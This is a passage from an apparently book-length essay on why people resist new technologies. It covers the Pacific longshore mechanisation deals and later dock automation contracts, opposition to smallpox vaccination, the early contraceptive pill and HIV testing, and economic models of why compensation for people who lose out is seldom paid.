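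### "A" men, "B" men and casuals

Three groups of men worked on the docks. The fully registered "A" men were union members and had first choice of jobs. Partly registered "B" men took the jobs the "A" men left, and casuals hired by the day came last. Only "A" men received money from the fund, although all three groups handled the cargo that paid for it.

"B" men also had no say in the deal. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) reports that they paid dues but had no vote, and had to sit in a separate part of the balcony at the San Francisco local's meetings. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 of them from the docks after secret hearings, without revealing the charges. Weir was one of the 82 and a committed opponent of Bridges, but his account of the money agrees with the official one.

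The "A" men gave up work rules on behalf of the "B" men, who could not vote and would receive nothing. Future longshoremen had no vote either. The writer Eric Hoffer, then working on the San Francisco docks, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions inherited from earlier generations. But if a union could never trade away a rule on behalf of future members, it could never change any rule. The "B" men had a stronger complaint, because they already worked on the docks and the union could have let them vote.

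### Why the employers paid

Employers paid because the union's consent was valuable to them and the union could do them great harm. It represented longshoremen all along the coast and in Canada's Pacific ports, so a shipping line could not easily avoid a strike by using another port. Ships earn nothing while they sit in port, and the strikes of 1934 and 1948 had shown how long the union could keep them there.

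The work rules also had a cash value. If four of the eight men in a hold were resting at any time, employers were paying twice the wages that the work required. Keesling describes the agreement as a purchase of the longshoremen's "property rights" in these rules. Both sides understood that it was a buyout, and during the negotiations they argued about what the employers were buying and how much they should pay.

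The daily penalty for stoppages suggests that employers were also paying to avoid them. They could have waited for the union to weaken, but that would have postponed the savings, and they might have lost.

### Whether the price was too low

More than a third of the members who voted in 1960 opposed the agreement. Many critics thought the union had settled for too little. Carlsson puts the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, roughly seven times the size of the fund.

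A rough estimate from Keesling's annual figures is that employers would have paid about $130 million more for labour by the middle of 1966 if output per hour had stayed at its 1960 level. This estimate favours the critics, because it ignores the cost of the new machines and assumes that just as much cargo would have come at the higher price. Even so, the fund was probably less than a quarter of what employers saved on labour.

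But the union had not expected savings on that scale. In April 1960 its delegates decided to ask for $3 million for the following year, and by October the union had won $5 million a year, which was still low compared with what employers eventually saved.

Longshoremen also complained that the early savings came from harder work rather than from machines. Men wrote "Bridges loads" on warehouse walls to mock the heavier slings. Weir cites a union bulletin showing that accidents on the Pacific Coast rose 20% in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. By 1963 Bridges was demanding that employers bring in machines faster. The employers were reluctant to spend the money, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023).

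The pay guarantee was not needed at first. Trade boomed, partly because of military shipments to Vietnam, and hours worked on the coast were 12% higher in 1966 than in 1960. About $13 million was left in the fund, so the union voted to give some 10,000 full-time longshoremen $1,200 each.

The next agreement, in 1966, raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee. This was a costly mistake, because the union's members soon needed the guarantee. Containers carried 494,000 tons through West Coast ports in 1960 and more than 8.7 million tons in 1970, and hours of work fell by 26% between 1966 and 1970.

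The second deal also looks much cheaper for employers than the first. By the same rough method, they saved about $560 million on labour from 1967 to 1970 alone, while the new fund cost them $34.5 million over five years. Of the longshoremen who voted, 42% opposed the deal. Weir reports that it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but won in San Francisco, where pensioners could vote.

### The dispute of 1971 and 1972

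When the second agreement expired, about 15,000 longshoremen began the coast's first general strike in 23 years. The strike closed the ports for 134 days between July 1971 and February 1972, interrupted for more than three months by a court injunction that President Nixon obtained.

The main disagreement was over who should pack and unpack containers. Much of this work had moved from the docks to inland warehouses, where members of another union, the Teamsters, did it for lower-cost employers. The ILWU wanted the work back and a guaranteed week's pay. It also objected to "steady men", the skilled workers whom companies employed permanently to run the new equipment instead of hiring them through the union's hall.

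The settlement guaranteed "A" men pay for 36 hours a week and "B" men pay for 18, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. Employers capped their spending on the guarantee at $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

The union soon lost part of what it had won. A federal board that controlled wages cut longshoremen's first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and they did not recover the difference until 1974. In May 1972 a federal judge struck down the container tax and the rule reserving nearby container work for the ILWU.

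Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, concludes that the strike did little to settle who would control the pace of mechanisation. But the pay guarantee was a real gain, because it restored the protection the union had dropped in 1966 and extended some of it to "B" men. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* (2025) says the employers' group still guarantees a weekly income to eligible registered workers who cannot get full-time work, including those who lose work to technology.

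Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director until 1967, judged the original deal much more favorably in a 1979 book. He called the longshoremen's losses a temporary setback, caused more by unexpected developments than by the plan itself. He pointed out that nobody had been laid off and that West Coast longshoremen enjoyed "a unique degree of lifetime security". The average "A" man earned $8,626 in 1970 and $16,410 in 1977, a rise of about 20% after inflation.

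Fairley had helped to negotiate the agreement, so he was defending his own work. His evidence is good for the "A" men, whose numbers shrank as they retired and who earned more for fewer hours. It shows little about the casuals, because employers hired them by the day and could stop calling them without laying anyone off.

### New York and London

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and were more combative. In the 1960s the mediator David Stowe wrote in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* that every contract renewal there in ten years had led to a strike and a federal injunction.

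New York's longshoremen eventually sold some of their work rules too. Under a contract settled after a strike in 1964 and 1965, employers could cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17. In return, they guaranteed regular longshoremen pay for 1,600 hours a year from 1966, whether or not there was work. The next contract raised this guaranteed annual income to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year.

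This was a better promise than the Pacific one because it covered work lost to slumps as well as to machines, but it was riskier for the port. Employers financed it largely through charges on cargo, so the cost per ton rose as work disappeared and more men drew the guarantee. Higher charges gave shippers a reason to use other ports, which would leave less cargo to fund payments to the same men. In 1977 shipping lines had to agree to a coast-wide programme to cover shortfalls in local funds. The New York guarantee later ended, while the less generous Pacific one survived.

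By Fairley's figures, the number of longshoremen fell by 35% on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts between 1960 and 1970, compared with 10% for registered longshoremen on the Pacific. He thought the ILWU's cooperation made the change faster and less costly. But the Pacific ports also had rapidly growing trade with Asia and shipments for the war, so the agreement explains only part of the difference.

London's dockers fared worse. From early 1968 until 1970, their union refused to work most of the new container berths at Tilbury, downriver from the city, while it bargained over terms. Ships went to Rotterdam and to Felixstowe, a small English port outside the national scheme that protected registered dockers' jobs. London's old docks closed one after another between 1967 and 1981. They were too cramped for container ships and would probably have closed anyway, but the ban helped Felixstowe win trade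 that Tilbury could have had.

London's registered dockers received severance pay, and from 1972 they had strong protection against compulsory redundancy. But they did not control the neighbouring ports, so a boycott at Tilbury could only redirect containers, whereas the ILWU could close a whole coast.

### The 2024 strike and the contract that followed

The ILA still has that kind of power in the eastern United States. In October 2024 about 45,000 of its members struck for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years, Fortune (2025) reported. The top hourly rate will go from $39 to $63. The union suspended the strike on condition that the two sides also agree on automation, which they did in January 2025.

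The *Master Contract* between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, runs until September 2030. It prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also prohibits remote control of the cranes that load and unload ships. The previous contract had already barred full automation.

Employers can still introduce other technology if they follow a set procedure. A terminal must notify the union and negotiate locally for up to 120 days over crews, training and new work. If they don't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay most new technology for several months but cannot veto it. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for longshoremen.

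The contract allows new semi-automated cranes for stacking containers on land but requires at least one operator per machine when trucks and ships are both being served. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers promised one added job for each new crane. It adds that the cranes still need less labour than the older methods, and that the added jobs in New Jersey are in maintenance rather than operation. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 of these cranes to its existing 116.

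ILA president Harold Daggett claimed that the contract gave "full protection against automation". That is true of fully automated terminals, which it bans at least until 2030. For semi-automated cranes, it provides jobs and a hearing, but each container will probably still take less work to move.

Newcomers do better than the "B" men did. From October 2026, a new worker starts at $30 an hour and can reach the top rate, $54, after four qualifying years.

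### The cost to everyone else

Port operators and shipping companies say that limits on automation leave US ports behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune. Importers and consumers pay any extra cost but take no part in the negotiations.

At $54 an hour, one added full-time worker for each of Virginia's 36 planned cranes would cost about $4 million a year in basic pay. The ban on full automation may cost more, but that depends on how much cheaper a fully automated terminal would be.

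The Pacific Maritime Association (2019) argued for automation at Los Angeles by comparing terminal charges per container. It reported that West Coast terminals charged 90% to 165% more than their main East Coast competitors, and projected that the share of US imports from Asia handled by Los Angeles and Long Beach would fall from 56% in 2003 to 42% by 2030. But West Coast employers had held a contractual right to automate since 2008, while the East Coast contract prohibited full automation, so limits on automation can hardly explain the West Coast's higher charges.

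The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2023) also questions whether automation is a "silver-bullet" for moving cargo faster. It argues that the worst problems at Los Angeles and Long Beach come from the whole supply chain, so faster cranes would not fix them. Employers have a better case when they cite the savings of the 1960s and 1970s. Labour cost per ton on the Pacific coast fell by a third between 1960 and 1977, or about two-thirds after inflation, even though hourly labour costs nearly quadrupled. A deal that kept the old rules would have denied buyers of the goods most of that gain.

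Strikes also harm people outside the docks. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at Los Angeles and Long Beach, some 2% of the ports' workers, were negotiating a new contract. Employers warned that a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026), which did not report automation as an issue. Schuler's *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (2026) reports that more than 110 trade associations urged the two sides to settle as the 20 November deadline arrived.

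A larger dispute over automation may follow on the same docks. The ILWU has become more opposed to automation since accepting it in 2008, and in 2019 it fought plans for automated equipment at Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The Journal of Commerce (2026) notes that the main West Coast contract expires on 1 July 2028, two weeks before the Olympic Games open in Los Angeles.

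## Three medical technologies whose critics were partly right

People who objected to smallpox vaccination, the early contraceptive pill and the first HIV test were protecting their health, their children or their privacy, whereas the weavers and the tomato pickers fought to keep an income. All three technologies did much more good than harm, and some of their critics made false claims about them. But the technologies also did real harm, much of it from the way governments and doctors used them.

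### Compulsory smallpox vaccination

Vaccination gave a child cowpox, a mild disease that protects against smallpox. From 1840 the Poor Law guardians, the local officials who ran poor relief in England and Wales, offered vaccination free to the poor. In 1853 Parliament made it compulsory for every infant within three months of birth. At first a parent who refused faced a single fine or prison term, and heavy local opposition kept the authorities from enforcing the law strictly (Beck 1960, *Issues in the Anti-Vaccination Movement in England*). An Act of 1867 let the courts punish the same parent repeatedly, with a heavier sentence each time, until the parent gave in. Even the chief medical officer, Sir John Simon, disliked the repeated penalties, according to *The Politics of Prevention* (Porter and Porter 1988). From 1871 every local authority had to employ a vaccination officer to find defaulters.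 Only four boards of guardians held out for the next five years, according to *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement 1853-1889* (Ross 1967).

Opponents who said that vaccination did not work were wrong. Charles Creighton, one of their most distinguished spokesmen, argued that it could not protect anyone because smallpox came from the vapours of decaying matter. But when doctors in Glasgow revaccinated more than 400,000 people during an outbreak in 1901, none of them caught smallpox, according to *Progress in State Medicine* (1903). People who refused had 2,255 cases between April 1900 and May 1902. The city had a little over 750,000 inhabitants, so if the revaccinated had fallen ill at the same rate as everyone else, they would have had roughly 2,500 cases. These figures come from an advocate of compulsory revaccination and include some cases from before most of the revaccinations,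 but neither flaw could produce a gap that large.

The opponents had a better case about infection. Until the 1890s most vaccinators worked from arm to arm. They scratched cowpox into a child's skin, waited about a week for a blister to form, and used its fluid, called lymph, to vaccinate other children. If the first child had syphilis, the others could catch it. *The XIX century smallpox prevention in Naples and the risk of transmission* recounts that vaccinators in Naples took their lymph from babies abandoned at an orphanage, whom they vaccinated within hours of arrival. They chose the healthiest-looking babies as donors, but a baby can carry syphilis for weeks before showing any sign of it.

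For a long time doctors denied that vaccination could transmit syphilis. In 1856 Simon asked leading doctors in Britain, France and Germany whether they had any reason to suspect that lymph carried syphilis or similar diseases. Nearly 600 replied, and almost all said no. The Ohio State Medical Society's *Vaccinal Syphilis*, which reports the survey, also lists eight vaccinators who had together performed about 435,000 vaccinations without seeing a case.

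That record was weaker evidence than it looked. When an event has not occurred in n trials, statisticians put the upper limit on its probability at about 3/n, so the eight vaccinators had shown at best that the risk was probably below one in 145,000. That figure also assumes that they would have recognised every case and that cases occurred independently, but cases came in clusters, because one infected child could supply lymph for dozens of people. An 1882 notice, also titled *Vaccinal Syphilis*, passed on newspaper reports that 58 soldiers in Algiers had caught syphilis from the lymph of a single infant. Most vaccinators could therefore go a whole career without seeing a case, even though a few saw many at once. In 1871 the surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson, one of Simon's inspectors, described two such clusters to a parliamentary committee, and doctors could no longer say that vaccination never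 transmitted syphilis.

The poor bore more of the risk and the punishment. Public vaccinators treated poor children together at stations, where they could catch infections from one another, while the children of richer families saw a doctor at home. A fine that a merchant could easily pay might take a large part of a labourer's wages, and under the 1867 Act the labourer might have to pay it repeatedly. Thomas Gordon Collins, a London bookmaker, complained to an official inquiry in 1889 that the authorities took "working men, like myself" to court but left the clergy and other people of standing alone. Spiked's *History shows us why vaccines must be voluntary* (2021), an opinion piece against compulsion, quotes his evidence and says he was right. One man's complaint doesn't show how officers chose whom to prosecute, but repeated fines would have hurt the poor more even if officers had summoned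 everyone equally.

### The Royal Commission and the conscience clause

Collins gave evidence to a Royal Commission that the government had set up after the Commons rejected a bill to repeal the vaccination laws. According to *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1904), the commission was to find out how well vaccination worked, what injuries it caused and how to prevent them. Its members included Hutchinson and two men who later signed a minority report against compulsion. It took evidence from leading anti-vaccinationists and from supporters of vaccination, including Simon.

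The Royal Commission on Vaccination reported in 1896 after seven years' work, and the medical journal *The Hospital* summarised its findings in *The Report of the Royal Commission on Vaccination*. The commission found that vaccination clearly protected people against smallpox. It also accepted that a very small proportion of vaccinated children developed serious skin infections or gangrene, and that some had died. It thought syphilis from vaccination was extremely rare, but no amount of care could rule it out as long as the vaccine lymph came from people.

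Calf lymph, which vaccinators took from the skin of infected calves, removed the risk of syphilis. Campaigners had asked for it since the early 1870s, but it became standard only in the 1890s. The commissioners wanted the state to ensure that every vaccinator could get it. They also recommended sterilised instruments, a separate tube of lymph for each child, and vaccination at home. *The Hospital* remarked that the poor would then be vaccinated as the well-to-do always had been.

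Most of the commissioners wanted to keep vaccination compulsory but relax enforcement. *The Hospital* agreed that harsher penalties were useless against people who would go to prison rather than give in. The Vaccination Act of 1898 included what became known as the conscience clause, which let a parent escape punishment by satisfying a magistrate, within four months of the birth, that he "conscientiously" believed vaccination would harm the child's health.

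Magistrates had to tell conscientious parents from careless ones, and they did it inconsistently. In 1901 *Annotations*, in the same journal, complained that some magistrates gave certificates to fathers who merely said they would take the risk. In 1907 a new law let parents make a sworn declaration instead of arguing their case in public. The declaration cost between a shilling and one shilling and sixpence, according to *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), whose title suggests the journal disapproved of the change. Vaccination remained nominally compulsory until 1946.

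Relaxing the law risked smallpox outbreaks, and Gloucester had already had one. The city's guardians stopped prosecuting parents who refused vaccination in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of its children were unvaccinated. In 1896 at least 1,981 people there caught smallpox and 434 died, about one in every hundred inhabitants. Nobody had measured the risk of syphilis from vaccination well, but it cannot have been nearly that high. Parents therefore did best to accept vaccination and demand calf lymph, although for most of the period poor parents had little chance of getting it.

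The opponents also succeeded partly because of vaccination itself. Porter and Porter point out that by 1898 it had made smallpox uncommon enough for Parliament to risk being lenient.

### The high-dose contraceptive pill

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Enovid as the first contraceptive pill in 1960. The agency judged the pill safe largely because it was so effective at preventing pregnancy and childbirth, which are dangerous. Junod (1998), in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive, Enovid*, writes that nobody at the time anticipated its main danger, thromboembolism, a blood clot that blocks a vessel leading to the lungs, heart or brain. Doctors reported the first case in 1961, in a 40-year-old woman taking Enovid for endometriosis, according to *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism*. Proving the connection took most of the decade.

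National death figures were little help in judging whether the pill caused fatal clots, because any effect would have been too small to stand out. In England and Wales, women's death rate from clotting rose by 31% between 1956 and 1965, but men's rose by nearly 36%, as the health minister told Parliament in Hansard's *Thrombosis deaths of women*, so the figures gave no sign that the pill was to blame. In 1965, 978 women of childbearing age died of these conditions, and each 100,000 pill users would have added only about three deaths to that total. To detect such a small effect, British researchers compared pill use among women who had died of clots in 1966 with pill use among other women from the same doctors' practices. They published their first results in 1967.

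| Women | Deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| British married pill users aged 15–44: clots caused by the pill | about 3 |
| US pill users aged 20–34: clots caused by the pill | at most 1.9 |
| US pill users aged 35–44: clots caused by the pill | at most 13.7 |
| US women aged 20–44 not on the pill: pregnancy and childbirth | 3.6 |
| British women who had ever used the pill: extra deaths from circulatory disease | 20 |

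The first four rows come from *Thromboembolism, Oral Contraceptives, and Cigarettes* (Frederiksen and Ravenholt, 1970). For the American figures, Frederiksen and Ravenholt assumed that the pill alone explained why deaths from clots had risen faster among women than among men since 1961. Both worked in the population office of the US foreign aid agency and might have been expected to favour the pill, but this assumption would tend to exaggerate its dangers. Even so, they found it about as risky as pregnancy for the average woman, and much riskier for women over 35.

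The last row comes from a later and larger British study by Beral, which followed women over time and counted deaths from all circulatory diseases. The extra deaths among pill users were well above the deaths from pregnancy among women who had never used the pill. They also rose with age, smoking and years of use, so the average overstates the danger to a young non-smoker. The study suggests the early official estimates were too reassuring, especially for older smokers.

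### Safer than what?

Officials defended the pill by comparing its risks with those of pregnancy. Britain's chief medical officer said that a woman would have to take it for 16 years to equal the risk of a single pregnancy. Black and Watts (1972), in *Advising patients on the risks of oral contraception*, explained why this could mislead. They began with a standard comparison of yearly deaths among a million users of each method. The pill caused 20 deaths directly, and 3 more women died in pregnancies it failed to prevent, for a total of 23. Condoms caused no deaths directly, but 28 women died from the resulting pregnancies. The figure for the diaphragm was 52.

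The pill therefore looked safest. But couples who used a condom and a diaphragm together had few pregnancies, and about 6 per million of these women would die, compared with 13 even on the newer low-dose pills. Most women on the pill also meant to have children later, so they would face the risk of pregnancy as well as the risk of the pill, and comparing the two as alternatives made no sense. Black and Watts concluded that the pill was the safest choice for a statistically average woman but not for many of the real women a doctor would see.

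A woman could weigh these risks only if somebody told her about them. Two-thirds of American women in a 1970 Gallup poll said their doctor had never told them about the risks, according to PBS's *The Pill and the Doctor/Patient Relationship*. Some doctors did not know the risks, because they learned about drugs from the companies that sold them. Others thought women were suggestible and would develop any side effect they heard about.

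### The 1970 Senate hearings

In January 1970, when about 9 million American women were taking the pill, Senator Gaylord Nelson opened hearings on whether users were "adequately informed" of its dangers. Time's *The Pill on Trial* reported that critics outnumbered defenders seven to one on his witness list. Women and Social Movements' *Senator Nelson's 'Pill Hearings'* notes that the list included no pill users. The only women who testified were two doctors, Elizabeth Connell and Mary Lane. Lane was the clinical director of a contraception service.

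Members of D.C. Women's Liberation disrupted the sessions and demanded that women be allowed to testify, according to Health/PAC's *The Male Feasance of Health* (1970). One of them, Alice Wolfson, told reporters that doctors were letting companies foist unsafe contraceptives on "uninformed women". PBS stresses that the group did not oppose the pill in principle.

Some of the scientific criticism went too far. Hugh Davis, the first witness, argued that the pill's hormones probably caused cancer in women because they had caused it in five species of animals, and everything known to cause cancer in people also caused it in animals. Time magazine pointed out that many things cause cancer in animals but not in people. Davis had also helped invent a rival contraceptive, an intrauterine device not yet on sale.

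The pill's defenders worried that the publicity would frighten women away from it. Connell feared that they would give up birth control altogether, according to Society for Menstrual Cycle Research's *How the Pill Gave Birth to the Women's Health Movement* (2010). Alan Guttmacher, the president of Planned Parenthood, testified that the hearings had set off a "stampede" away from the pill, as UPI's *Doctor cites undue alarm on pill* reported. The worry was reasonable because a woman who stopped taking the pill and used nothing else ran a greater risk of dying in pregnancy. But pill use fell for only about three months, according to Women and Social Movements, and doctors could have reduced the danger by explaining the alternatives along with the risks.

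### The leaflet and the lower dose

In June 1970 the FDA ordered manufacturers and pharmacists to give every user of the contraceptive pill a short leaflet on its benefits and risks. In *The Role of Epidemiology in the Regulation of Oral Contraceptives* (1984), Sobel, an FDA official, calls this step novel and traces the idea to a panel of experts that the agency first convened in 1966. So the protesters probably hastened the leaflet but did not originate it.

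Under the first rules, the packet carried a warning that clots could be fatal, but doctors could decide whether to hand out the fuller booklet, according to the legal case *In Re Certified Questions*. *The Patient Package Insert and Pharmacist Liability* reports that new rules in April 1978 required much more detailed information for patients about clots, cancer and harm to unborn children.

Lower doses did more to reduce the harm. In 1970 British and Scandinavian researchers compared the number of clots reported for each brand with its share of sales, and found that the risk rose with the dose of oestrogen. Manufacturers and doctors then moved to lower-dose pills. According to Sobel, pills with more than 50 micrograms of oestrogen (the original Enovid had 150) fell from 38.1% of the US market in 1973 to 17.1% in 1980, while those with 35 micrograms or less rose from 0.7% to 28.5%.

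The risk has fallen but not disappeared. *An overview of the development of combined oral contraceptives containing estradiol* estimates that pills with less than 50 micrograms lead to 8 to 10 clots in the veins per 10,000 women a year. The rate is 4.7 for women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill, and about 20 for women who are pregnant or have just given birth. A more recent review, *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*, gives a larger relative increase, of three to four times, and estimates about one death from clots in the lungs per 100,000 users a year.

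Leaflets warning of the pill's risks helped women less if they had no safer method to switch to. *The Contraceptive Pill in Ireland c.1964–79* describes how many women there in the 1970s took the pill despite its risks because they could not get other contraceptives.

### The HIV test before there was a treatment

A test for antibodies to HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, became available in 1985. Blood banks used it to keep infected donations away from patients, which was plainly worth doing. Testing people for their own benefit was harder to justify because doctors had no effective treatment for those who tested positive.

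Critics of HIV testing had a lot to lose. When AIDS first appeared, mostly among young gay men, people called it "the gay plague", and health services openly discriminated against gay men who sought care, according to *The history of AIDS exceptionalism*. *Implementing Routine HIV Testing* adds that people with AIDS also faced discrimination in housing, jobs and insurance, and that some commentators wanted to quarantine them all. The US armed forces began testing recruits in October 1985 and rejected those who tested positive. A positive result could help a person plan for the future or protect a partner, but they could also lose their job if the wrong people saw it.

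An infected person's choice can be written as a simple rule. Learning the result was worth it, for that person alone, if

T > r × D

Suppose, with invented figures, that knowing the test result is worth 5 to a person, that they would lose 100 if employers, insurers or landlords found out, and that the chance of this happening is 20%. The expected loss is 20, so the person does better not to take the test. If strict confidentiality cuts the chance to 3%, the expected loss falls to 3 and the test becomes worthwhile. An effective treatment that raises the value of knowing to 200 makes the test worth taking even if everyone finds out.

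This rule leaves out other people, whom public health officials had in mind when they promoted the test. They expected people who tested negative to take more care to stay uninfected, and people who tested positive to avoid passing the virus on. Some gay organisations advised men not to be tested. In 1985 that advice was reasonable for the men themselves, but less good for their partners, who might catch the virus from someone who did not know he had it.

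Officials dealt with the conflict by making the test safer to take. *Implementing Routine HIV Testing* describes the special procedures they recommended. Doctors usually relied on spoken consent for blood tests, and often did not ask about each test separately. For HIV, they were to get specific consent, preferably in writing, and to counsel the patient before the test and when giving the result. They were also to keep the results more strictly confidential than other medical information. Many US states wrote such requirements into law.

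Doctors in Britain tested some patients for HIV without asking them. From 1978 the haemophilia centre at London's Royal Free Hospital kept a blood sample from each patient's visits, and in 1985 it found that 112 of its patients had HIV. A public inquiry later concluded that clinicians had failed people with bleeding disorders by testing stored samples without their knowledge or consent. *The UK Infected Blood Inquiry*, a clinician's personal reflection, argues that formal written consent was not required when the centre began storing samples, and that doctors gave patients their results in person. Both points can be true, but a positive HIV result in 1985 was much more dangerous to a patient than the result of an ordinary blood test, so the usual practice of the time was a poor guide to whether doctors should have asked for consent.

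### After treatment arrived

Drug combinations that could control HIV came into use in 1996, so an early diagnosis could now save a patient's life. The written consent that had protected people in 1985 had become an obstacle to testing, because it took time and made the test seem like something to fear. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended testing patients routinely unless they refused, without a separate consent form.

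San Francisco's public hospital system had dropped its consent form that May. By June 2007 doctors there were doing 44% more tests than expected from the earlier trend, and new positive results had risen 67%, from 8.9 to 14.9 a month, according to *Simplifying Consent for HIV Testing*. If the number of patients stayed about the same, the additional tests found infections at about one and a half times the rate of the earlier ones. This suggests the form had kept some of the people who most needed the test from getting it. There was no comparison group, so other changes in the city may have contributed, but the rise was large among homeless and uninsured patients, who had the most to gain from simpler rules.

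The people who defended written consent for HIV testing in 1985 were right about the danger. Twenty years later, treatment had improved so much that requiring written consent did patients more harm than it prevented. Stigma remained, so patients still needed confidentiality and the right to refuse a test.

### Harm that the benefit did not require

A shearing frame saved money by doing the croppers' work, so its owner could not keep both the savings and the croppers. The medical technologies, however, could be made less harmful and still work. Calf lymph protected children from smallpox without the risk of syphilis, and the pill still worked after manufacturers removed most of the oestrogen. In the terms of the earlier inequality, these changes reduced L, the loss to the opponents, without much reducing G, their gains from the technology.

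The HIV test fits this pattern less well because some people benefited from the harm. An insurer that knew who was infected could save money by refusing to cover them. Confidentiality removed that saving, so insurers had a reason to resist it, while nobody had a similar reason to resist cleaner lymph.

Even reforms that hurt few people came slowly. Campaigners for calf lymph waited about twenty years, and the first patient leaflet came nine years after the first reported clot. This was partly because doctors feared that admitting a small risk would scare people away from a large benefit. But denying the risk gave parents less reason to trust doctors about smallpox once they learned that doctors had been wrong about syphilis. The reforms also did nothing for people already harmed, and payment for vaccine injuries came much later.

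Changing the terms on which a technology was offered satisfied only the opponents who had objected to those terms. D.C. Women's Liberation wanted women to know the risks and decide for themselves, and the leaflet gave them part of that. By contrast, Porter and Porter report that the leading anti-vaccinationists ridiculed the campaign for calf lymph throughout the 1880s and 1890s, although calf lymph would have removed the danger of syphilis they warned about. In Gloucester, more than 80% of infants were still unvaccinated in the 1920s, a generation after calf lymph had become standard.

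## Why compensation is often promised and seldom paid

Schmitz and Seckler estimated that the tomato harvester would still have been an excellent investment if someone had compensated the pickers for their lost wages, but nobody did. In the earlier example, 100 workers lose a total of 16,000 and everyone else gains 30,000, so paying the workers 20,000 would leave both sides better off.

### Why the bargain breaks down

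Before the winners can compensate the losers, somebody has to identify both groups and bring them together. Britain's 700,000 or so hand spinners worked at home, with nobody to negotiate for them. Winners can be just as scattered, as were the Americans who paid slightly less for canned tomatoes.

Workers also have to give up their bargaining power before they receive most of the money. They can bargain only while they can still obstruct the machine, but most of their loss comes after it is running. Suppose the winners promise the 100 workers 20,000 in ten yearly instalments of 2,000. After one payment, the machine is in place and the workers have gone. The winners can save 18,000 by stopping, and they have little reason to continue unless a court or a strike can force them. Workers who foresee this will reject the promise at the start, even though both sides would gain if it were binding.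 Economists call this a commitment problem.

A promise of compensation often has to be kept for a very long time. In the United States, long-serving workers who lose their jobs typically earn 15% to 25% less for the rest of their working lives, a total loss of about $220,000, according to The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy research group. It concludes that, without insurance against such losses, it is in these workers' interest to oppose the changes that cause them.

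Paying workers a lump sum in advance avoids the risk of a broken promise, but those who gain from a new machine may not have the money until it has made a profit. A contract to pay later helps if the workers have a union that can enforce it. A government's promise is less secure because a later legislature can repeal it. The Pacific longshoremen were also protected by their ability to close the ports even after containers arrived, and they used that power to win back a pay guarantee they had given up.

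### A majority that votes against its own gain

Compensation also matters when nobody knows who the losers will be. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed that a majority can reject a change that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational and indifferent to risk. Its example was trade reform, but the argument applies to any change with uncertain winners.

In their example, 60% of workers are in a declining sector and 40% in a growing one. Say there are 100 workers, and the change makes each of them either $20 richer or $20 poorer. All 40 in the growing sector gain. Of the 60 in the declining sector, 20 move to the growing sector and gain, while the other 40 lose. Together, the 60 winners gain a total of $1,200 and the 40 losers lose a total of $800, so the country is $400 better off.

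If everyone knew who would manage to move, the change would pass by 60 votes to 40. But nobody in the declining sector knows. Each worker there has a one-in-three chance of gaining $20 and a two-in-three chance of losing $20, an expected loss of $6.67. So all 60 vote against the change, and it fails.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a change that leaves most of them worse off, but they then find out who lost and can reverse it. They learn nothing from a change they reject, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo. A 2004 comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform*, adds that people who move into the growing activities will vote to keep the change, so mistaken reforms may last too.

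Compensation could turn the vote in favor of the change. If each of the 60 winners gave up $13.33, the losers would get back their $800 and every winner would still keep $6.67. Workers in the declining sector would then have a chance of gaining and no risk of losing, so they would vote yes. After the change, however, the 60 winners are a majority and can save $13.33 each by voting to end the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that transfers may fail for this reason. Workers who expect the winners to break the promise still face an expected loss of $6.67, so they vote no.

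The example fits a law to allow or ban a machine better than an employer's decision to buy one, because few technologies need a majority vote to be adopted. An employer does not need the workers' votes, so it has even less reason to offer them compensation.

### When the losers' power goes too

A group strong enough to block a technology could instead allow it and tax the gains. *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the group might refuse because the technology threatens its power as well as its income. Once it has lost power, it can't collect the tax or force anyone else to compensate it.

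Suppose a ruling group earns 10 from an old technology and could collect 15 in tax from a better one. If it is sure of staying in power, it gains by allowing the new technology. But if the change would cut its chance of staying in power to one half, its expected tax falls to 7.5, and it does better by blocking the technology. The risk of losing the other benefits of power would give it still more reason to block it.

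Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany had 5,856. Russia had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357, though both were much larger. Landowners stood to lose from industrialisation in all four. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political power, and German landowners later used it to get tariffs that protected their crops. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared that industry would bring revolution, so they held it back. Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of why the countries differed speculative, and Russia's poverty would have limited its railways anyway.

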